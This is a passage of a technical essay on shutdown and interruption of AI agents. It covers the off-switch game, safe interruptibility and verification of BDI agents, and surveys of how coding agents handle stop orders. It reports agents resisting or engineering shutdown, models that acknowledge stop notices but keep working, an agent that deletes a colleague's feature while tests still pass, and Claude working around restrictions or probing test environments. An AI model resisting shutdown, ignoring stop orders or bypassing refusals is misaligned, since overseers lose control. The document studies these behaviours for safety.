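If the reward for being shut down is too small, the agent tries to prevent the shutdown. If the reward is too large, the agent tries to cause the shutdown, and might do harm so that people will press the button. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly equals the value of its work. That value changes as the agent learns more, so the reward would have to change with it.

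A method called utility indifference makes this adjustment automatically. Soares and colleagues prove that the resulting agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and until then behaves as if no one ever will. One problem this causes is that an agent writing software to control heavy machinery won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make the machinery obey the button, because it places no value on a shutdown that works properly.

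The agent may also arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent compares outcomes as if no one will press the button, it counts only the heads outcome, values building the arm at 10, and builds it.

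Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for blocking the button would help, because an agent that still had a reason to avoid shutdown would look for ways to avoid it that the penalties didn't cover. They concluded that the problem was unsolved, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent stably indifferent to correction as an open design problem.

### Making the order informative

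In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting for that decision is worth 6, because the robot keeps the gain and avoids the loss. The robot leaves its off switch working because the person's decision provides information about whether the action would help or harm them.

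This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident and the person less reliable. If the person makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting immediately. But if the robot is also 95 per cent sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so the robot bypasses the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger is that a robot with a mistaken model of what people want may be equally confident.

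Later research confirms that these conditions matter. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* notes that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

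*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the robot must already be trying to do what is best for the person, which nobody knows how to ensure. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent might test whether drugs do, and would resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on its uncertainty, and proves that these utilities guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game.

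### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about an off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Outdoor jobs therefore average 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

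Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though no one will interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. If the best next action is worth 1 and an interruption forces the agent to take one worth 0, Q-learning still uses 1. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa uses 0.5 on average and learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

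Orseau and Armstrong's proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so at first it must sometimes carry on after a person presses the button. With the constant in one of their formulas set to 1, the chance of this is 10 per cent when the agent has been in a situation 100 times and 1 per cent after 10,000 times. A smaller constant lowers the chance, but the agent then explores less. A designer could keep a separate power switch that always works, but the proofs would not cover frequent use of it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to treat scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for but not try to avoid.

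### Which worries apply to a BDI agent

An agent with a fixed plan library only runs stored plans, so it can't disable its stop button unless one of them contains that action. It doesn't choose actions by predicting how a shutdown would affect its goals. Soares and colleagues accept that programmers can easily make simple agents obey a button, but they think the difficulty begins when an agent can consider ways to avoid obeying.

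A stored stop plan also makes the agent's behaviour depend on the order. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks some arguments that agents will resist shutdown leave out this dependence. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a cleaning robot can give cleaning a high priority and still have a plan to stop cleaning when its owner tells it to. Thorstad also objects that even if staying switched on helps with one goal, an agent may have others, such as respecting people's wishes, that favour shutting down.

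A fixed library can still contain resistance that nobody intended. Suppose a programmer writes this plan to help the robot recover from brief power faults:

```
+motor_power(off) : true <- motor_power(on).
```

If the owner turns off the motors but leaves the computer running, the robot will turn them on again. The programmer can find such plans by looking for every action that affects the motors' power, the radio or the stop button. Delegation also remains a problem, since even a simple agent can leave other machines running. Deciding what a safe stop involves is still a problem too. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent is constructing a building, halting all the machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, while making the site safe might take hours or days.

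The incentive to avoid shutdown can return when the agent makes its own plans. Suppose the agent uses a planner that simulates possible courses of action and prefers those that achieve the most goals. If its model includes the owner often stopping the robot outside the study, the planner will favour a route that avoids the study. It may also close the study door if that is one of the available actions. This can happen without a goal of staying switched on, because the planner counts an interrupted task as a failure.

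If the designer leaves interruptions out of the model, the planner will assign no value to the equipment that makes them possible. It might turn off the radio to save power, for example. A better approach is to require every plan to keep the stop channel working. For a planner with a few dozen well-defined actions, a programmer can check which ones could disable the channel. This becomes much harder when the agent can write its own software or persuade people to act for it.

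Learning can reintroduce the problem even if every plan is fixed. If an agent records how often each plan succeeds and counts interruptions as failures, it will gradually stop choosing the plans that people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted runs can introduce another bias. In the warehouse, the remaining records would all come from dry days, so the robot would learn nothing from them about working in the rain.

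## Testing and proving that interruptions work

A designer who has written stop plans, suspend methods and priority rules still needs evidence that they work together. The cleaning robot's charging and kitchen plans each work on their own, but together they left the robot sweeping at the dock with its brush off.

### Stating what should happen

In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe a logical language for stating requirements precisely enough that a program can check them. Its basic statements include:

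- B(*x*): the agent believes *x*.
- G(*x*): the agent has the goal *x*.
- A(*x*): the last action to change the agent's surroundings was *x*.
- P(*x*): *x* is true in those surroundings, which are usually simulated.

The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The cleaning robot's requirements could then look like this:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
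| The robot deals with every low battery | □(P(battery(low)) → ◇(A(charge) ∨ A(call_owner))) |
| The wheels stop within three cycles of a stop order | □¬P(overdue) |
| A dropped goal does not return | □(B(dropped(hall)) → ¬G(clean(hall))) |
| The robot resumes sweeping only in the right conditions | □(A(sweep(kitchen,2)) → (P(at(kitchen)) ∧ P(brush(on)))) |

The low-battery formula begins with a condition in the robot's surroundings, so a robot that never notices its low battery fails it. However, a robot that waits a week to charge still passes, because "eventually" sets no time limit. This also means no test can show that a robot fails the formula, since the robot might charge after the test ends. For testing, the designer should replace "eventually" with a deadline.

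The language has no operator for "within three cycles", so the tester has to add a counter to the simulated environment. The counter starts when the stop order arrives, and `overdue` becomes true if the wheels are still turning after three cycles.

The formula for dropped goals works only if the stop plan records `dropped(hall)` and the plan for a new order deletes that record before adopting the goal again. The formula would then detect a standing rule that recreates a cancelled task. The formula for resuming uses the robot's actual location because the robot could wrongly believe it was back in the kitchen.

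### Why testing covers so little

Suppose an agent is running two plans of 10 steps each. The number of ways to interleave them is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first plan:

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

Three plans of five steps each can interleave in 15! / (5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756 ways. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. If a single alarm can arrive before the first step, between any two consecutive steps or after the last, there are 21 points at which it can occur, which makes 3,879,876 different runs. Testing them all at one second per run would take about 45 days. The intention function rules out many of these runs, but the tester can seldom tell which ones remain, because delays, failed steps and new events all affect the order of steps.

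Even a single task can have too many execution paths to test. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts the paths through a tree of goals and plans. If a goal has two plans, each with one action that can succeed or fail, there are four paths. Most BDI platforms try another plan when one fails, which raises the number to six: either plan succeeds immediately, either succeeds after the other fails, or both fail, in either order.

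The number of ways an agent can succeed or fail grows very quickly in larger trees. One tree has 62 actions, three levels of goals and two plans for each goal. Without retries, an agent can succeed in 128 ways and fail in 614. With retries, it can succeed in about 6.3 trillion ways and fail in about 18 trillion. A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

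Winikoff and Cranefield assume that every part of the tree has the same structure, which is unrealistic, so they also examined a workflow with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. The workflow has 294,912 successful paths without retries and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with retries, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

They count whole paths because an agent's history can affect what it does next. This matters particularly for interruptions, since a resumed plan starts in whatever situation the alarm's handler left.

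Random testing is unlikely to reach the paths where the agent fails. For a tree with three plans per goal and a 5 per cent chance of each action failing, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that the agent fails 72 per cent of the time without retries but only 0.81 per cent of the time with them. With retries, a tester would therefore see only about one failure in 123 runs.

The tester also has to judge whether each run was correct, which is different from whether the agent achieved its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that successfully turns every light at a junction green. Similarly, a robot that finishes cleaning the hall after its owner told it to stop has achieved its goal but behaved incorrectly.

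A follow-up paper, *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017), uses a weaker criterion that only requires tests to take every branch of the program at least once. The table compares the two criteria for agents that retry failed goals.

| Actions in the tree | Successful paths | Tests needed to take every branch |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 363 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 776 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
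| 627 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

A tester could realistically run this many tests. For three of the four trees, the BDI program still needs more tests than a conventional program of the same size with a typical amount of error handling. The exception is the tree with 776 actions, where the conventional program could need up to 6,940 tests.

Winikoff stresses that testers generally regard covering every branch as a minimum. Branch coverage is a particularly weak test of interruptions, because one low-battery alarm would cover the charging plan's branch, whichever step the robot had reached. The tests could miss a fault that appears only when the alarm arrives at a different step.

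### Exploring every choice with a model checker

Model checking systematically searches all the runs a program can produce, rather than testing a sample of them. Dennis and colleagues built AJPF, a model checker for BDI programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier choice and try another option.

AJPF runs the agent's interpreter on this machine and checks the formula at the end of each reasoning cycle. If the agent reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back to the last choice with an untried option. When several agents are active, AJPF also tries different orders of running them, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains. If a run violates the formula, the programmer can follow that run to find the fault.

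The agent's real sensors and motors are outside the program, so the tester has to replace them with a model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) does this by trying every possible combination of percepts each time the agent senses its surroundings. The cleaning robot's battery can be low or not and the dock can be free or not, which makes four combinations. Ten readings then allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences, though AJPF can skip many that lead to states it has already explored.

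One of these sequences exposes a fault in the robot's program. The battery runs low while the dock is free, so the robot chooses its charging plan, but another robot reaches the dock first. The `charge` action fails, and because the low battery produces no second event, the robot never considers its other plan, which is to call the owner. A test with only one robot in the house would not reveal this fault.

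The designer could add a plan for an occupied dock, or assume that the dock stays free once the robot has set off. The assumption is reasonable in a house with one robot but not with two. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions to be explicit so that users can judge them. In one of their examples, a robot searches a nine-square grid for a person trapped after an earthquake. They prove that it will find the person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

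Without assumptions of this kind, the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions. A model checker can prove that the cleaning robot always sends a stop command to its motors, but not that the motors stop. AJPF measures progress in reasoning cycles, so the designer also needs the limit on reaction time to convert three cycles into seconds.

The 2011 paper includes a case study with two robots on a grid of 25 squares. One robot looks for two pieces of garbage and takes them to the other, which burns them. The researchers checked that the first robot eventually both intends to continue checking the grid and believes that it is checking it. They compared AJPF with earlier work on the same example, which used Java PathFinder directly and Spin, another model checker.

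| Model checker | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored far fewer states than the others but took about 1.4 seconds for each, while Spin explored more than 5,000 a second. These timings are old, and Dennis and colleagues note that Java PathFinder had already become much faster since the earlier work. Dennis, Fisher and Webster also made AJPF export its models to Spin and to Prism, which can calculate probabilities (*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, 2013).

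The property holds if the robot intends to continue at just one moment, so the result does not establish that the robot returns to its search after every delivery. Proving that would require a formula of the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", which can take more work to check. In another of the 2011 examples, where three agents bid for a job, AJPF explored 281 states for a formula of this kind and 79 for a simpler one. The state count also grew exponentially with the number of agents.

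### Simulating the timing

An ordinary test on a fast, lightly loaded computer may never produce the delays that cause trouble in use. A discrete event simulator lets the tester control these delays. It keeps a list of timed future events and jumps from one to the next. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) connects such a simulator to a BDI interpreter so that the same agent program can run in simulation and on the final machine. The program has to get the time and any random numbers through the simulator, so that a tester who finds a fault can repeat exactly the same run.

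The simulator can treat different amounts of agents' work as one event. At the coarsest level, an event covers a full reasoning cycle of every agent. At finer levels, it covers one agent's cycle or one phase of that cycle (sensing, deliberating or acting). An event could also cover a single change inside the interpreter, but Baiardi and colleagues consider this indistinguishable from the phase level when viewed from outside the agent.

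They tested the first three levels on 17 simulated drones, with 16 followers keeping a circle around a moving leader. They deliberately wrote a simple program that worked well only if the drones stayed closely in step, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows whether the drones kept formation when their cycle rate was constant.

| What one event covers | 1 cycle per second | 2 cycles per second |
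|---|---|---|
| A full cycle of every drone | Yes | Not tested |
| A full cycle of one drone | Yes | Yes |
| One phase of one drone's cycle | No | Yes |

The coarser simulations hid the fault because they left no time between a drone sensing and acting. When Baiardi and colleagues let the cycle rate vary substantially, the simulation that ran one drone's cycle at a time also showed that one cycle per second was too slow. They then ran the same program on a desktop computer with each drone in its own thread, and the errors resembled those in the phase-level simulation. They did not test it on real drones.

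The experiment did not include alarms, but the same gap matters for a stop order. Suppose a robot runs one cycle per second. It senses at 0 seconds, deliberates until 0.4 and then starts moving. If, at 0.1 seconds, its owner orders it to stop, the robot still starts moving at 0.4 and does not read the order until it senses again at 1 second. In a simulation that runs the whole cycle instantly, the robot would already be moving when the order arrived, so the tester would never see it start moving after an order to stop.

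### Monitoring the agent in use

A model or simulation can leave out something that matters in the real world, so an agent in use also needs a runtime monitor. This is a separate program that checks the agent's behaviour against its requirements while it runs. For a stop order, the monitor could work as follows:

1. When the order arrives, start a two-second timer.
2. If the wheel sensors report that the robot is stationary before the time is up, cancel the timer.
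3. Otherwise, cut the power to the motors and record the failure.

The monitor should receive the stop order directly and read the wheel sensors itself. If it relied on the agent's beliefs, it would miss a failure to stop whenever the agent had not read the order or wrongly believed that it had stopped. The monitor should also run on separate hardware so that it keeps working if the agent's computer crashes. But to check that a dropped goal does not return, it needs a record of the agent's goals, so the interpreter has to report every change to them.

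A deadline monitor detects a failure only after the deadline passes, so the designer should set the timer according to how much room the robot has. For some requirements, the monitor can prevent harm. It could check each sweeping command before passing it to the motors and block it if the robot is not in the kitchen. The agent would then need a plan for handling blocked commands, or it might keep repeating them.

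The monitor can also make mistakes, such as cutting the power because of a faulty wheel sensor, so its logic needs checking too. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explores such checking for a "consequence engine", a component that applies safety and ethical rules to a robot's possible actions. Writing the decision-making part as a BDI agent lets AJPF check it.

### Injecting the alarm at every step

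Testers can't try every possible run, but they can trigger the alarm at every step of one run. Winikoff and Cranefield used a similar technique to check their path counts on a real BDI platform, JACK. Their test program controlled which plan JACK tried first and whether each action failed, and ran every combination. For two small trees, it produced exactly the 6 and 162 paths they had predicted.

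To test interruptions, the tester also has to control when the alarm arrives:

1. For each step, write down what should happen if the alarm arrives there. Specify whether the agent should suspend, finish or abort the task, and how soon.
2. Run the task without an alarm and log every step, including subgoals, waits and clean-up methods.
3. Repeat the run from the same starting point with the same random numbers, but inject the alarm after the agent has chosen the first step and before it acts.
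4. Repeat it with the alarm during the step, then with the alarm after the step but before the agent next senses its surroundings.
5. Do the same for every other step in the log.
6. Let each run continue until the agent has resumed and finished the task, or has ended it for good. After an abort or a stop order, keep the agent running long enough to see whether the goal returns.
7. Repeat the procedure for each kind of alarm, including a stop order, and then with a second alarm while the agent is handling the first.

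For each run, the tester should record when the alarm arrived, when the agent noticed it and when the agent finished dealing with it. The record should also include what happened to the interrupted task, whether its clean-up finished, and any steps the agent repeated or missed. The tester can use the formulas from the beginning of the section to check much of this automatically.

The table shows the results this test would give for the original cleaning robot if the robot always ranks charging above cleaning and finishes each action before starting the next. Each row covers three runs, one each with the low-battery alarm before, during and after the step.

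| Step at which the alarm arrives | What the robot does after charging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `!clean(kitchen)` | Tries to sweep rows 1, 2 and 3 at the dock | Fail |
| `sweep(kitchen,1)` | Tries to sweep rows 2 and 3 at the dock | Fail |
| `sweep(kitchen,2)` | Tries to sweep row 3 at the dock | Fail |
| `sweep(kitchen,3)` | Nothing, because it has finished the kitchen | Pass |

Nine of the 12 runs fail, but someone who tried the alarm only during the last row would conclude that the robot worked. After adding a resume method that returns the robot to the kitchen and turns on the brush, the programmer should run all 12 again. The new method's steps also need testing, because the battery could run low again on the way back.

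For two interleaved 10-step plans, the procedure needs 60 runs for each kind of alarm. Those runs cover only one of the 184,756 possible orders of the steps, so the tester should repeat the procedure with other orders. Testing 100 randomly chosen orders would take 6,000 runs, or 100 minutes at one second per run. The tester should save every failing run and repeat it whenever the plan library changes, since a new plan can bring back an old fault.

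Some test runs should use the real robot. A simulated motor stops on command unless the tester has made it fail, and a simulated button stays pressed for as long as the tester chooses. On the real robot, the tester can press the stop button briefly during a long action and check whether the signal lasts until the agent next senses its surroundings.

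## Interrupting agents built on language models

In many newer agents, a language model (a program trained to generate text) chooses each action, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out. These agents have no plan library. Coding agents, which write and test software, work this way.

Anthropic describes the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code, as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, along with general instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far.
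2. The model generates a response. This may include tool calls, which are requests to do things such as read a file or run a command.
3. The harness runs the tools and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation again, including the new results, and generates another response.
5. When a response contains no tool calls, the loop ends and the user gets the answer.

Each response and its tool calls make up one pass of the loop. A turn is all the passes between the user's request and the final answer.

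| | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| How news arrives | As an event | As text added to the conversation |
| What happens in one cycle | The interpreter selects an event, a plan and an intention, then runs one step | The model generates a response, and the harness runs the tools it requests |
| Where the goals are | In the set of intentions | In the conversation |
| How a goal is dropped | The interpreter deletes the intention | The model reads a message about it and stops working on it |

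A language-model agent may have its goals only as text, without the explicit data structures that *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes in BDI agents. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login bug and update the project's README, then tells it to leave the README alone. The conversation now contains both the request and its withdrawal, and on every pass through the agent's loop the model has to work out that the second cancels the first. Claude Code can give some models tools for keeping a task list, but its loop continues for as long as the model requests tools, regardless of what is on the list.

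The text can also disappear, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the summary kept the request to update the README but left out the cancellation, the agent would take up the dropped goal again. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness includes in every request to the model.

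An agent can receive new information from sources other than the user. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a Monitor tool, which runs a command in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. The tool can therefore alert the model to a new error in a server's log, but the model has to decide whether the error matters more than its current work.

### Sending a message while the agent is working

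A user who sees an agent going wrong can send it another message without stopping it. Developers call this steering. The harness normally adds the message between passes. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how Pi, one of the programs that can run the OpenClaw agent, does this. Pi runs all the tool calls in the model's latest response to completion, then adds any waiting messages to the conversation just before the next response.

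Steering therefore can't cut a pass short. Suppose the model takes 30 seconds to generate a response that requests three commands, which run one after another and take four minutes each. A message that arrives just after the model has started will wait 12.5 minutes. In the formula for reaction time, *p* would be 750 seconds, compared with one second in the shuttle application.

Some products also let the user hold a message until the turn ends. The table shows how four of them handle a message sent during a turn. The information comes from Anthropic, GitHub and Kiro, and from Vaughan's *Slash Command Queueing* (2026) for OpenAI's Codex.

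| Product | To reach the model during the turn | To wait for the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Press Enter while tools are running | Happens if the turn ends first |
| Copilot SDK | Choose "immediate" | Choose "enqueue", the default |
| Codex CLI | Press Enter | Press Tab |
| Kiro CLI | Use steer mode | Use queue mode |

These labels don't guarantee when a message will take effect. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user of the Codex desktop app reports that a steered message took effect only after the current turn had finished. A designer who relies on steering should measure how long a steered message takes to take effect.

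When the message arrives, the model still has to reconcile it with work already done. In an example from GitHub, a user asks Copilot to rebuild a login system around sessions, then tells it to use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) instead. Any files the agent has already changed to use sessions stay that way until it changes them again. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends telling the agent that it need not restart, because an ambiguous message can make it throw away finished work.

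All this assumes that the user notices the problem in time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that an agent should recognise when it is about to make an important choice and show that choice to the user. It finds that current coding agents provide little support for this. Myers and Morley's consultation requirements did something similar in TIGER, but programmers had labelled the choices in advance.

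### Cancelling work that is already running

A user can also interrupt the turn itself. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked an agent to update a README file. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

In Claude Code, the Escape key interrupts the turn, but the harness then immediately sends any messages the user had queued. If the user had queued "then update the README", the agent would start on the README. To prevent this, the user has to take back the queued messages before pressing Escape.

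Another key combination sends queued messages without waiting for the current tools to finish. If the agent is running a command that can move to the background, the harness moves it there, and the command keeps running while the model reads the message. Someone who uses this key combination to send "stop the deployment" may therefore leave the deployment running until the model acts on the message. If the agent is only writing a response, the same key combination interrupts the turn.

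Several things can outlast a turn:

- **Background commands.** In a local session with a user present, Claude Code sets no time limit on these. A command that reaches its normal time limit usually moves to the background instead of stopping.
- **Sub-agents.** These are further model loops to which the main agent has given part of the work. Anthropic provides a separate key combination that kills all the background sub-agents in a session, which the user has to press twice within three seconds.
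- **Commands started by sub-agents.** If the main agent was waiting for the sub-agent, any background command the sub-agent started ends when the sub-agent does, even if the user interrupted it.

An agent can also exceed limits set on the whole run. A programmer can cap the number of passes, but if a message is still waiting when the agent reaches the cap, Claude Code may start a new turn for it and restart the count from zero. A spending cap applies to the total across messages and also stops background sub-agents. Spending can still exceed the cap, because the cost of a response is known only after the harness receives it.

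In Devin, another coding agent, a user can cancel a sub-agent and later resume it with a new prompt, so cancelling is closer to suspending. In OpenClaw, pressing the Stop button cancels the commands belonging to a request. OpenClaw then waits for their processes to be cleaned up and reports if it couldn't confirm this, so the user knows to check for anything still running.

Aborting a task in Harland and colleagues' sense involves more than ending a process, because it includes cleaning up. Killing a command partway through a database change, for example, may leave the change incomplete. A BDI programmer can write an abort method for this in advance, but a language-model agent usually has to work out the clean-up after the interruption, and it can't do that if the user has stopped the loop completely.

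### Changing the task partway through

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested interruptions within a single response. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before their answer, and the researchers cut this off at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its usual length. They used mathematics and programming problems and five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They could not test commercial models this way because the companies' interfaces don't let anyone add text in the middle of a model's reasoning.

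They tried three kinds of interruption:

| Interruption | What sometimes went wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer now | The model continued its reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer |
| Work faster | The model gave up reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent |
| Here is a correction to the problem | The model doubted the correction and kept to the original problem |

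In one programming problem, a jury first gave scores from 0 to *y*, and a correction changed the range to 1 to *y*. One model noticed the correction but kept returning to the original statement. For interruptions 30 per cent of the way through, Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80 per cent of the errors after a correction to this kind of doubt about the correction. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when corrections arrived late.

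They reduced the problem by adding a sentence, written as if the model had produced it, stating that the correction really came from the user. This fully solved it on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on harder mathematics and on programming. The added sentence would presumably also make a false correction more convincing, so a harness should add it only after checking who sent the correction.

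These problems each had a single answer and involved no tools. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were using websites, where earlier clicks and entries remain in place. They adapted 165 tasks and usually interrupted the agent 60 per cent of the way through. In each interruption, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

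When the user added a requirement, the strongest of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 tasks, while Mistral Large 3 completed 36. Most of the agents that succeeded adapted within about ten actions. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting place. The agent didn't change the starting place on the map, so its answer was for the old route. It had resumed a step whose conditions no longer held, like the cleaning robot that tried to sweep the kitchen from its dock.

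The study shows less about how much interruptions harm performance. Without the extra message, Opus completed only 22 tasks, because the original request left out information it needed. A fairer comparison would give another group of agents the full request from the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. All its agents must meet the same final requirements, but some get them at once and others in stages, with or without reports of faults along the way.

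Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *SWE-Shift*. They let a coding agent work for a while, saved its files and conversation, and continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change relevant to the task, such as a colleague's edit, a revised goal or a tool that now worked differently. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, introducing the change at nine different points in each. The table gives results for four of the systems.

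| System | Success without a change (%) | Success with a change (%) | Share of successes that survived the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 18.3 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4 | 12.1 | 25.1 |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. No system succeeded in both continuations of any scenario when a tool or login session changed so that earlier ways of calling it no longer worked, or when the agent had to recheck outdated evidence before relying on it.

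An agent could pass the original tests and still mishandle the change. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent used the feature at first, then deleted it while fixing the original problem, and all 39 original tests still passed. In another, a cancellation arrived after the agent had caused an effect outside its workspace. The agent compensated for the effect but failed to preserve work in its own files.

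The low scores show that an agent's success on an undisturbed task is a poor guide to how it will cope with an interruption, but they don't mean that the agents ignored three-quarters of the changes. Some of the drop may come from stricter scoring, since the changed version could also require the agent to recover properly and obtain fresh evidence. An agent had to pass every check that applied, so a nearly correct result counted as a failure.

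Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by telling the agent that something had changed, letting it look at the current state, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 per cent. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated text was part of the problem, though most attempts still failed after it was removed.

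The scoring method can reverse a result. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared how models performed when they kept thinking as interruptions arrived and when their thinking was suppressed. Thinking raised every model's score under the main judge but lowered it under an independent judge.

### Asking a model to stop

An order to stop should be easier for an agent to follow than a new requirement, because the agent doesn't have to work out how to stop. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with agents checking a server's disk space, memory and running programs. After each agent's first or second command, a notice told it to stop, issue no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

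GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. When the notice to stop was in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the check. In a repeat of the test with the notice in the output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test measures noticing an order separately from obeying it.

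A model may have good reason to ignore a notice in a command's output. Anyone who can write to a file or web page that the agent reads could put a false order there, so developers try to make models resist such orders. A coding agent therefore needs an equivalent of AgentSpeak's check on who sent a message, such as a stop button that only its user can press.

Munirathinam then moved the decision from the model to the harness. A small program checked every tool result for the stop notice and ended the loop when it found one. Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the program stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the models had to decide for themselves. Detecting the notice guaranteed a stop, so the more informative result is that the program stopped none of 60 runs that had no notice. It acts only between tool calls and can't stop anything running outside the loop.

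Agents built on language models differ from BDI agents mainly in how they carry out a stop order. A BDI interpreter needs a plan for handling the order, but once it deletes an intention, that intention's remaining steps can't run. A language model has to understand the order, identify which part of its work the order applies to, and keep generating responses that comply for the rest of the conversation.

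The harness can enforce a complete stop by not calling the model again, but it can't make the agent drop just one of several goals, because it has no separate record of them. When the user cancels the README update in the earlier example, the harness has no goal to delete and can only block actions, for instance by rejecting any tool call that would edit the README. Claude Code lets programmers add such checks, called hooks, which run outside the model. Blocking actions works for one file but not for a goal that the agent could pursue in many ways.

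According to Anthropic, when the harness refuses a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Trying a different approach is useful if the call failed because of a typing error. But if the refusal was meant to stop the work, an agent that tries something else has confused an abort with a failure, the same mistake that would have made CALO send a second clearance request.

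Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger response to attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When a classifier flags such an attempt, the system blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the whole task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the model from trying another route, but it also means that a false alarm stops the entire task.

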